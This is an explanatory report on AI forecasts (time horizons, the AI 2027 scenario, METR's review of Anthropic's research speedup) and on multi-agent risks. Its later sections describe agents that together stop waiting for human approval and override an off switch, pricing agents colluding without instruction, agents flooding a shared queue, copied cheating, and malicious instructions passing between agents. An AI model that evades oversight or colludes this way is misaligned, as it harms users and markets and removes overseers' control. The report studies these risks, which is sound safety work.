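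| Capability | METR, March 2025 | Continuing the trend gives a horizon of about 7 hours in November 2026 | Up to 27 hours | Too slow |
| Capability | AI 2027 scenario, April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench by the end of August 2025 | About 75% | Too fast |
| Capability | Todd, 2025 | 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark at the end of 2026 | 94% in September 2026 | Too slow |
| Capability | Cotra, January 2026 | A horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026 | Up to 27 hours in November | About right |
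| Capability | *METR Time Horizons*, early 2026 | Growth in horizons will probably slow in 2026 or 2027 | No slowdown by November 2026 | Open |
| Capability | Forecasting Research Institute panel, April and May 2026 | AI will beat top professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations in about 2047 to 2050 | Not yet | Open |
| Adoption | Sam Altman of OpenAI, January 2025 | Agents will join the workforce in 2025 | Agents spread mainly in coding | Too fast |
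| Adoption | Dario Amodei of Anthropic, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code in 2025 | It wrote a smaller share | Too fast |
| Adoption | AI 2027 scenario, April 2025 | Personal-assistant agents will struggle to gain wide use in mid-2025 | They struggled | Right |
| Adoption | AI 2027 scenario, April 2025 | The largest AI company will earn $38 billion a year in September 2026 | Anthropic earned about $65 billion | Too slow |
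| Adoption | Andrej Karpathy, October 2025 | Agents will need about a decade to work like employees | They do well at software but are unreliable on long office tasks | Open |
| Economy | Todd, 2025 | Most of the economy will carry on as normal for a while | No large effect on GDP or employment by October 2026 | Right |

AI Forecast Ledger counts only one of its five settled forecasts as correct, the forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three of the four misses, including Altman's and Amodei's, predicted too much progress by 2025. Todd, by contrast, found that almost everyone predicted too little, but the two collections contain different kinds of forecast. The Ledger picks the most prominent predictions, which tend to be bold claims with short deadlines, while Todd mostly scores surveys.

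Todd suggests expecting what company leaders predict for the next six months to take between six and 18 months. The verdict on Altman's prediction can depend heavily on how strictly a grader reads its wording. A lenient grader could say that coding agents had joined the workforce by the end of 2025.

### From one hour to 27

In March 2025, the best AI model had a time horizon of about an hour, and METR had found that horizons doubled about every seven months. If a horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every d months, after t months it is:

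h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

With a starting horizon (h₀) of one hour and a doubling time (d) of 7 months, the formula gives a horizon of about 7 hours after 20 months. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. Growing from 1 hour to 27 hours in 20 months takes about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months.

METR's own estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months. At that rate, a one-hour horizon would have grown to 47 hours over the 20 months. The simplest explanation for the difference is that growth sped up during the period, although METR also fits its trends to many models instead of drawing a line between two points. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days (4.4 months) in 2025.

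He also describes a forecast that overestimated the pace of progress. There were reasonable arguments that larger training runs would bring horizons to 8 hours by August 2025, but GPT-5, released that month, reached 2 hours and 17 minutes.

*METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It forecast that growth would slow once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets. A company can quickly increase that share while it is small, but once it is large, spending on reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. METR's November estimate matches the earlier rate, so growth had not slowed by then, but the forecast runs to the end of 2027.

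### Why the comparison is rough

METR measured the one-hour and 27-hour horizons on different tasks. When METR changed its task set in January 2026, it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. In November it added harder tasks, and if it overestimated how long those tasks take people, the 27-hour estimate is too high.

ErnestScribbler considered an error of a factor of 2.3. If an error that large affected only the November figure of 27 hours, the true horizon could be anywhere from 12 hours, which implies a doubling time of 5.6 months, to 62 hours, which implies 3.4 months. To bring the doubling time back to seven months, the November figure would have to be nearly four times too high.

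Noise in the task lengths may also inflate the longest horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tentatively suggests that correcting for it would lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, though any reduction from 0 to 60% remains possible. A 30% cut would lower the 27-hour horizon to 19 hours and make the doubling time 4.7 months. METR made that estimate for an earlier set of tasks, so it may not apply to the new ones.

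METR's trend was therefore almost certainly too slow for this period, though the exact gap is unknown. The paper also projected that agents would be able to do many month-long software tasks within five years, or by early 2030. A month of work is about 167 hours, which is 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. Agents would reach that horizon around September 2027 if horizons doubled every 3.6 months, and in mid-2028 if they doubled every seven months.

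Cotra's original forecast did better than she expected in March. In January 2026 she predicted a 24-hour horizon for the end of the year, with an 80% chance of it being below about 40 hours. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and she called her predictions for software much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was weak evidence for revising the forecast in either direction, because its confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess.

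### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a detailed story about the near future. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research with agents and creates superintelligence during 2027. The scenario showed the path its authors thought most likely, but their median forecasts were later.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, had already written a forecast in 2021 called "What 2026 Looks Like". Scott Alexander, another co-author of AI 2027, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that a reader could mistake the 2021 forecast for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years that followed.

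*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the AI 2027 scenario with events up to early 2026. The table gives the paper's verdicts on the scenario's main predictions about agents.

| Prediction | The authors' verdict |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025: assistants can order food or add up a spreadsheet, but few people use them | Correct. The launch page for ChatGPT agent showed it booking a trip, but such agents struggled to gain users |
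| Mid-2025: coding agents take instructions through Slack or Teams and sometimes save days of work | Fairly accurate. Claude Code grew very quickly, though little of the use was through Slack or Teams |
| Mid-2025: agents are unreliable in practice, and the best cost hundreds of dollars a month | Broadly accurate. Coding agents may have been slightly more reliable than predicted |
| Late 2025: the leading company's new model is great at helping with AI research | Partly right. Agents helped a lot with coding and less with other research |
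| Late 2025: the leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals | Too large. The lead was zero to two months |

Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress on the scenario's quantitative predictions had been about 65% as fast as predicted. In July 2026, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75%. At that pace, an event that the scenario places 20 months after its publication would happen after about 27 months.

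The result depends on how they combined the predictions. A simple average of all 15 gives 75% for the early 2026 grading, and the median is 84%. Because seven of the 15 concern computing power, they preferred to average within each category first. They are also grading their own work, and a phrase such as "struggle to get widespread usage" leaves room for interpretation. They have published the spreadsheet of numerical predictions, so other people can check that part.

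Some forecasts missed by a wide margin. In an August 2025 comment on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), Aaron Staley noted that the best SWE-bench score was about 75%, while the scenario had predicted 85% by the end of the month. In a reply to readers, the AI Futures Project conceded that the scenario had overestimated how much AI was speeding up work in early 2025. The scenario's revenue forecast, however, was too low.

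### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, the AI 2027 group estimated that AI was speeding up AI progress to 1.7 times its historical rate, which put the world five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario on this measure (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's forecasting model had put the chance of this at less than 4%.

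The estimate is based on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. They guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

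If separate causes multiply each other's effects, AI's share of a doubling is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. The same calculation gives 1.2 for METR's low figure and 2.4 for its high one. The low result would fit Greenblatt's slower forecast of a 1.15 to 1.3 speedup this year, which Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The finding that the world is ahead of AI 2027 therefore depends on METR's central estimate being roughly right.

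METR's main published evidence is an Anthropic index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on the index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's view that this figure may be lower because the index understates Anthropic's earlier models or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

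Outsiders cannot check the rest, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could freely publish its main conclusions and say which findings relied on the removed material, but it reported that much of that material had several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the removed parts include METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing acceleration to AI. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version.

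The published graph allows another explanation. dprkay (2026) redrew it in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that one jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fitted the data quite well. Mowshowitz thinks the data on public models alone could support a single jump without lasting acceleration, but that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out.

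The acceleration may also be limited to certain kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all of them concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. METR likewise limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks.

Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already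 crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### What twice the progress implies

Cotra argues that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of 2. Capabilities improve through more computing power and better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If computing power still contributes one unit, total progress can double from two units to four only if better methods contribute three.

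Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, the two matter equally:

rate of finding methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, finding methods at three times the rate takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range is 4 to 9 times, which she raises to about 10 because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff report a speedup of about 12 times, although people are often poor judges of their own productivity. The necessary speedup also depends heavily on the assumption that labour and computing power matter equally, and it would be larger if computing power mattered more.

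Lifland and colleagues now forecast earlier dates than they did before. They think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather keep its automated researchers than the world's best human team working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Several simple projections, which give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, support the change, but most extrapolate from a year or less of data.

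### Slower forecasts

Other forecasters expect AI to take decades to match people across all office work. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

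Lifland and colleagues, by contrast, estimate a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The Institute polled its panel in April and May, before METR's assessment and OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result. Superforecasters also did worst in Todd's comparison of capability forecasts. Most forecasters expected the 80% time horizon to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026, but models reached that in April.

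Those misses are a reason to expect the milestone earlier than the panel forecast, but not necessarily as early as 2028. A benchmark score can rise quickly because models improve at one type of task. The panel's milestone requires success in every occupation, so difficulty with just one could delay it for years.

Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, made a ten-year prediction about agents on a podcast in October 2025, saying the bottleneck was "actually making it work". A year later, agents had rewritten Bun and completed most short desktop tasks, so progress on some of the weaknesses he saw has been quick. But agents still lose track of constraints in long office tasks, and at OpenAI they fail at most complex coding tasks in inference. It is too early to call him wrong, since only about one of the ten years has passed.

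FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company, helped to write the timeline forecast behind AI 2027 but expected superhuman coding agents to take about three times as long to arrive as its co-authors did, which would put their arrival in the early 2030s. Naam offers newer evidence for slower progress. He calculates that, at 80% reliability, the task lengths in the AI 2027 scenario are more than 110 times those that Google and OpenAI report from their own work. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario predicted. His comparison of task lengths has the same problems as his comparison with METR's chart. The slow growth is stronger evidence, unless OpenAI's staff gave agents harder work as the models improved.

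### Adoption and the economy

People started using AI at work somewhat faster than forecasting panels expected. According to Todd, most forecasters thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they had passed $100 billion by July.

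These figures cover all uses of AI, so they don't show how many customers run agents. Revenue can also rise quickly when a few customers use far more tokens. This is likely when customers run teams of agents, which often cost several times as much as a single agent for the same job.

A forecaster could badly underestimate AI revenue and still be right about GDP. The US economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, so $100 billion in AI revenue is only about a third of one percent of that, and some of the revenue comes from other countries. Customers may gain much more from agents than they pay for them, but a company that gets its software written faster may still need months to sell more or change its staffing.

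## Arguments that a system's risks cannot be read off its models

Safety testers usually assess models one at a time. Researchers have two main reasons to think this can miss risks in a system with many parts. First, tools, extra computation or private data may let the system do things its base model could not do in the test. Second, agents that behave safely alone may cause harm together. There is good evidence that these additions can make a model more capable, but little evidence of how much they increase its dangerous capabilities. The second argument relies more on theory and analogy.

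### Three kinds of non-model gain

Non-model gains are improvements in capability that do not come from a better base model. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, divides them into inference gains, systems gains and asset gains.

Inference gains come from using more computation when a model runs, for example on longer reasoning or more attempts. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A company that tests a model with little computation may therefore rate it as harmless when a user with more computation could get dangerous results. Anyone can also download DeepSeek's models and try to remove their safeguards, so restricting the strongest closed models offers less protection if a downloadable model can match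 their performance by using more computation.

AI systems gain capabilities from tools, scaffolds, partner models and fine-tuning, which is a small amount of extra training for a particular purpose. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first LLM agent to find a previously unknown security flaw. If a tester gave the same model only a basic scaffold, the model might find no flaws, and the tester might wrongly conclude that it could not help an attacker. Once someone publishes a better scaffold, others can copy it at almost no cost.

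Goemans and colleagues accept that most systems built on a model add little to what it can do. Big Sleep is also an imperfect example, because Google makes its own models and could have tested them with the same tools. The harder cases are scaffolds that outsiders invent after a model's release.

Asset gains are improvements in capability that come from things the developer does not have, such as classified data or specialised military hardware. For instance, a government could give a model its private list of undisclosed software flaws, and the developer could not test the effect without seeing the list. Only a few organisations hold such assets, and there is little public evidence of how much they add.

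These gains depend partly on progress in base models. Goemans and colleagues note that longer reasoning helped little until reinforcement learning made models better at using it, and that complex scaffolds can help stronger models more than weaker ones. An existing scaffold that seemed harmless could therefore become dangerous when someone puts a new model in it.

### Measuring gains in training computation

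Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for such improvements, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose developers train a model with an amount of computation C, and it scores higher once it has a search engine. Without the search engine, they would have needed a larger amount, C′, to reach the same score. Then:

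compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that learned to use a search engine, a calculator and three other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3's training took about 20 times as much computation, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training computation more than 20-fold. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools took only about 0.1% as much computation as its original training. The two models came from different families, so tools may not explain the whole difference.

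Fine-tuning for the enhancements in the paper typically cost less than 1% of what the original training cost, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For GPT-4, whose training computation cost an estimated $50 million, those shares would be $500,000 and $5,000, which means far more people can afford to enhance a model than to train one.

Compute-equivalent gain becomes misleading when extra training barely improves a score. If each tenfold increase in training computation adds s points to the score, an enhancement that adds g points has a compute-equivalent gain of 10^(g/s). A 20-point improvement therefore gives a gain of 10 if s is 20, but 10,000 if s is 5.

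In Davidson's paper, the gains above 1,000 times the training computation come from scientific papers and human feedback, neither of which is a restricted asset. This weakens one of the arguments for asset gains, because Goemans and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that specialised data can improve a model as much as 1,000 times the training computation would. For one hard mathematics test, a fitted curve gave a gain of 1,700 from training on scientific papers, but a direct comparison of models established only that the gain was above 67. Davidson and colleagues call some of the fitted estimates implausibly high.

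The ratio is undefined for many agents. No amount of training lets a base model open a web page without tools, so no value of C′ exists. The 2023 figures are therefore a poor guide to how much scaffolds add in 2026.

### Does the base model set the limit?

If a scaffold can only bring out capabilities a model already has, regulators could reasonably keep focusing on models. Goemans and colleagues discuss this objection and concede that many of the best-known systems, including Big Sleep, ran on models at or near the frontier. Some later results also support the objection. In one, a single Opus 5.5 agent built better web applications than a team running GPT-6 Sol at medium effort.

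But the same base model can perform very differently in different systems. In the mathematics experiment by Lattimer and colleagues, the best way of organising agents solved more than twice as many problems as the worst, although extra computation may explain part of the difference. A test of only the worst arrangement would have missed more than half of the problems the model could help solve.

Goemans and colleagues reply that non-model gains let more people reach dangerous capabilities, even if they do not raise the highest capability available. Suppose a system must score 60 on some test to be of real help in an attack. The best closed model scores 80 but has strong safeguards, and a free model scores 50. If a new scaffold raises the free model's score to 65, the highest score is still 80, but anyone can now use a system that scores above 60.

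This is a good reason to worry about scaffolds, but tests of models are still useful. A tester who expected a scaffold to add 15 points could have treated the free model's score of 50 as dangerous. Davidson and colleagues suggest such a safety margin, and give the example of Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a dangerous task as passed if the model succeeded as little as 10% of the time.

It is hard to decide how large the margin should be. It has to allow for scaffolds nobody has invented yet, but a very large margin would restrict harmless models. Goemans and colleagues want to keep model testing and add rules for systems, agents, companies and cloud services.

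### How groups of agents can fail

Even a good estimate of what a system can do would not show how its agents will affect each other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of agents by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal but fail to work together. For example, two self-driving cars may try to clear a path for an ambulance but block the road because one follows American rules and pulls right while the other follows Indian rules and pulls left. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as when several companies' agents overload a service they all need. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as when pricing agents together keep prices high.

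Miscoordination will probably become less common as models get better at communicating, but conflict and collusion could get worse, because more capable agents may be better at pursuing goals that harm others.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Risk factor | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
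| Information asymmetries | Agents deceive each other or fail to agree because some information is private | A seller's agent hides a fault from a buyer's agent |
| Network effects | A small change or error spreads through connected agents | One agent's wrong figure ends up in fifty reports |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours harmful behaviour | Companies keep the agents that win negotiations by bluffing |
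| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that react to each other create feedback loops | Trading agents sell because prices are falling, which lowers prices further |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or make threats they cannot take back | Two agents abandon a good deal because neither trusts the other to pay |
| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that no member has | Separate agents for planning, chemistry and laboratory work design a dangerous compound together |
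| Multi-agent security | Connections between agents give attackers new openings | A malicious instruction passes from one agent to the next |

The list can help testers decide what to look for, but it gives no estimate of how likely each problem is. The evidence is weakest for emergent agency, the only risk factor for which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* has no case study. Its authors knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents.

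The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that the taxonomy anticipated several incidents from 2025 and 2026. This is weak support for the taxonomy, which is so broad that few multi-agent incidents would fall outside it.

### A hundred agents with the same flaw

One of these network effects is easy to calculate. Suppose 100 investment firms each use a trading agent that has a 1% chance each day of selling everything because of a false rumour. If the agents' errors are independent, one firm's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, but if they are perfectly correlated, there is a 1% chance each day that all 100 agents sell and a 99% chance that none do.

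| | Independent agents | Perfectly correlated agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average number that fail per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 63% | 1% |
| Chance that ten or more fail | About 1 in 13 million | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | 0.01^100, or 1 in 10^200 | 1% |

A test of any single agent would find the same 1% failure rate in both cases. Real agents probably fall somewhere in between. If ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two agents, n the number of agents and p each agent's chance of failure, the standard deviation of the number of failures is:

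√( n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) )

For these 100 agents, it is about 1 when ρ is 0, 3.3 when ρ is 0.1, and 10 when ρ is 1, so even a modest correlation makes bad days much worse.

Correlation between failures matters more for some kinds of harm than others. If there is one failure a day on average, and each costs one customer a $50 refund, the average daily cost is $50 whether or not the failures are correlated. But a market that can easily absorb panic selling by one firm may crash if 100 firms sell at once.

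*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that failures could be correlated because many agents will probably run on a few similar base models. Almost all of the 30 products in the 2025 AI Agent Index already use GPT, Claude or Gemini models. That alone does not show how strongly their failures are correlated, because agents with the same base model can have different instructions, tools and contexts.

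Correlated errors also weaken systems in which one agent checks another. If a writer makes a certain error 1% of the time and an independent checker misses it 1% of the time, the error gets through in 0.01% of cases. If the checker always misses the error when the writer makes it, the error gets through in 1% of cases, as often as it would with no check.

Hammond and colleagues suggest using a greater variety of models, but variety can also cause problems. The two cars blocked the ambulance because they had learned different rules. A mix of models therefore makes most sense where agents check each other's work, and copies of one model may be better where agents have to coordinate.

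### Corrigible agents that stop waiting for approval

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that agents that are each corrigible alone can stop being corrigible as a group. An earlier paper, *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025), studied narrower cases with two agents.

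The proof builds on a 2017 model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which a single agent can act, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. Suppose an action is equally likely to gain $10 or lose $10. Acting at once is worth $0 on average. Waiting is worth $5 on average if the person approves the action only when it would gain money, because half the time the agent gains $10 and half the time nothing happens. The agent waits because the person has information the agent lacks.

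People also make mistakes. In the model, the person approves an action of value u with this probability:

P(approve) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u/β))

A larger β means more mistakes. If the agent's estimate of u follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it waits when:

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

An agent is therefore more willing to wait when it is less sure about the action and when it expects the person to make fewer mistakes. If σ and β are both 1, it waits when μ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

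Agrawal and colleagues then consider a firm with two advertising campaigns, each controlled by one agent. Each agent expects its own campaign to gain 0.48 if it runs alone, and the other campaign to lose 0.48. If both run, they split the budget 40/60, and the profit is the weighted average. The table gives agent 1's expected profit first and agent 2's second. It leaves out switching off, which is never the best choice for either agent.

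| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

Each agent waits if the other is switched off, because waiting is worth 0.49 and acting 0.48. If both are on and both wait, agent 1 can do better by acting (0.41 instead of 0.39), since this prevents the manager from running only campaign 2. Once agent 1 acts, agent 2 also does better by acting (0.10 instead of 0.03). Agent 1 then has no reason to go back to waiting, because waiting is worth −0.18 and acting −0.10. Both agents therefore launch their campaigns without approval, although each would expect more profit if both waited.

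The result depends on several assumptions. The agents choose at the same time, cannot communicate and know each other's beliefs. They share one human overseer, who knows the true profits but sometimes chooses badly. Both agents want the firm to make money and disagree only about which campaign will do so. Each can also override the overseer's off switch.

The agents in the example are barely corrigible to begin with, since 0.48 is just below the limit of 0.5. By the paper's formula, if they expected gains and losses of 0.2 or less, each would be willing to wait even if the other acted. A manager who always chose the most profitable option would also solve the problem, because waiting would never be worse than acting.

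Corrigibility does carry over to groups of any size when the value of all the actions together is the sum of their separate values. Agrawal and colleagues call this a "knife-edge" case because small departures from it can make an agent stop waiting. If running both campaigns added an extra 0.15, an agent that expected its own campaign to gain 0.4 would stop waiting when the other acted, but one that expected to gain 0.1 would still wait. A small departure therefore affects only agents already close to the limit. The paper reports similar failures with many other ways of combining the two values.

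An earlier version of the paper has a simpler example, in which two countries use agents to respond to cyberattacks. Agrawal and colleagues assign each agent a payoff of 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each agent therefore does whatever it expects the other to do. Unlike the advertising agents, these two might avoid the bad outcome, in which both act, if they could credibly promise to wait.

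The proof shows that testing each agent separately cannot rule out this failure, but it does not show how often the failure would happen. Today's agents do not calculate expected profits in this way. Many also run in scaffolds that block certain actions until a person approves them, so the agent cannot override that person simply by deciding to act. The result matters most for agents that already have permission to act on their own.

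### General intelligence from a network

Some researchers think that a network of agents could become far more capable than any of its members. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of less capable agents that hand tasks to each other. Tests of the individual models might then give no warning.

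They argue mainly that the strongest model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will use many cheaper, specialised agents and put their effort into directing each task to the right one. Shared protocols such as MCP and A2A make it easier to connect these agents. General intelligence could then emerge gradually, or suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator.

Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report that an orchestrator divides among agents with different tools. They say no single agent in the group can do the whole analysis. But that is largely because each agent lacks the others' tools. When Kim and colleagues gave a single agent and teams of agents the same tools, the teams were much better at financial analysis, but the single agent could already do some of the work.

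Progress in base models also makes it less likely that a patchwork will reach general intelligence first. When the paper appeared in December 2025, most models had time horizons below three hours on software tasks. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for groups that routinely solve many kinds of tasks that no member can solve alone. It is unclear whether any of 2026's large projects would count, because nobody tried one agent working alone with the same budget and enough time. The paper is about a future network, and few products yet let agents with different owners contact each other.

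Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), call the idea of a single, godlike AI mind "almost certainly wrong" and expect intelligence to grow through societies of people and agents. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of connecting individuals, such as language and writing. In their example, a Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding their role in the wider economy, so the system was more intelligent than he was.

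They also cite experiments on the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which produce something like a debate between different points of view as they work through a problem. Encouraging this debate made the models more accurate. But the debate takes place inside one model, so an ordinary test of that model would already include the benefit. The experiments are therefore not evidence that networks have abilities that tests of their models would miss.

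The comparison with human history has a similar weakness. People had to rely on groups partly because nobody could build a larger brain, whereas AI companies can both train larger models and connect them. Evans and colleagues worry that policies aimed at a single superintelligence would target a technology that may never exist, but a powerful system can depend on both a strong model and a large group. For example, the 1,000 agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 29 hours all ran on the same model.

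## Experiments on how groups of agents behave

Researchers have begun to test these arguments by putting groups of agents into artificial markets, offices and software projects. The agents often made the same choice at the same time, kept prices high without being told to, and copied each other's cheating. Newer models are better at settling conflicts and noticing lies, but cheating still spreads easily among some recent ones. Most groups consisted of copies of one model in a situation the researchers designed, so the experiments are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

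### Copies that make the same choice

Copies of a model with similar contexts and scaffolds tend to act alike even when they have thousands of options. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

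Duplicate titles do no harm, but similar behaviour can overload a shared resource. Anthropic also had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents set up programs that asked for a place about 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Similarity may not be the whole explanation. An agent that asked less often would probably have lost its place to the others, so a mixed group might have flooded the queue too. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents can agree on rules, though its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how cooperative the model is.

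Agents also move towards each other's opinions. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured this in groups of 50 copies, each of which supported one of two opinions. At each step, the researchers picked an agent at random, told it what the others supported and asked it to choose again. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula closely fitted the chance that an agent chose opinion A:

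P(A) = ½ × (1 + tanh(β × (m + h)))

Here m is the share of the group that supports A minus the share that supports B, β is the strength of the pull towards the majority, and h is the model's own preference for A. The function tanh is S-shaped and runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose β is 1.5 and h is 0.1. An agent chooses A 57% of the time when the group is evenly split, but only 11% of the time when 90% of the group supports B. A group that starts with 90% support for B will settle at about 88%, even though every agent slightly prefers A. If h were 0.2, the same group would shift to A.

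Groups of agents running Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, could get stuck in this way on more than 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with 30% for ChatGPT. On other pairs they recovered. Gemma groups always came back to preferring renewable energy over fossil fuels, for example. De Marzo and colleagues use the term "collective misalignment" for any result opposite to the one the group reaches from an even split, whether or not it is harmful.

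The paper also warns that a small number of manipulative agents could permanently change a group's opinion. In its main example, the researchers added 35 agents that never changed their minds to a group of 50, then removed them, and the group kept its new opinion. Thirty-five is not a small number compared with 50. The agents also had no memory and did not exchange reasons, so a real discussion could go differently.

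Group size also affects how agents behave. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), Flint, Aiello and colleagues found that interaction between agents could strengthen a model's bias, override it or create a new one. The effect did not grow steadily with the number of agents, and it differed between models. A test with five agents may therefore be a poor guide to how fifty would behave.

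### Sellers that avoid a price war

In a Bertrand pricing game, sellers offer the same product and buyers choose the cheapest, so sellers should undercut each other until the price falls to cost. Anthropic put three to eight agents in such a game, gave them identical costs and told each to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

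Sellers can profit from collusion without trusting each other. Suppose three sellers with costs of $10 all charge $16 and share one sale per round, so each earns an average of $2 a round. A seller that charges $15.99 instead makes $5.99 once. If the others respond with a price war that wipes out all profit, it would have earned about as much from three rounds of sharing. With eight sellers, each earns an average of only 75 cents a round, so it takes eight rounds of sharing to earn as much as undercutting once. Collusion should therefore be harder to maintain in larger markets, but Anthropic does not report how prices varied with the number of sellers.

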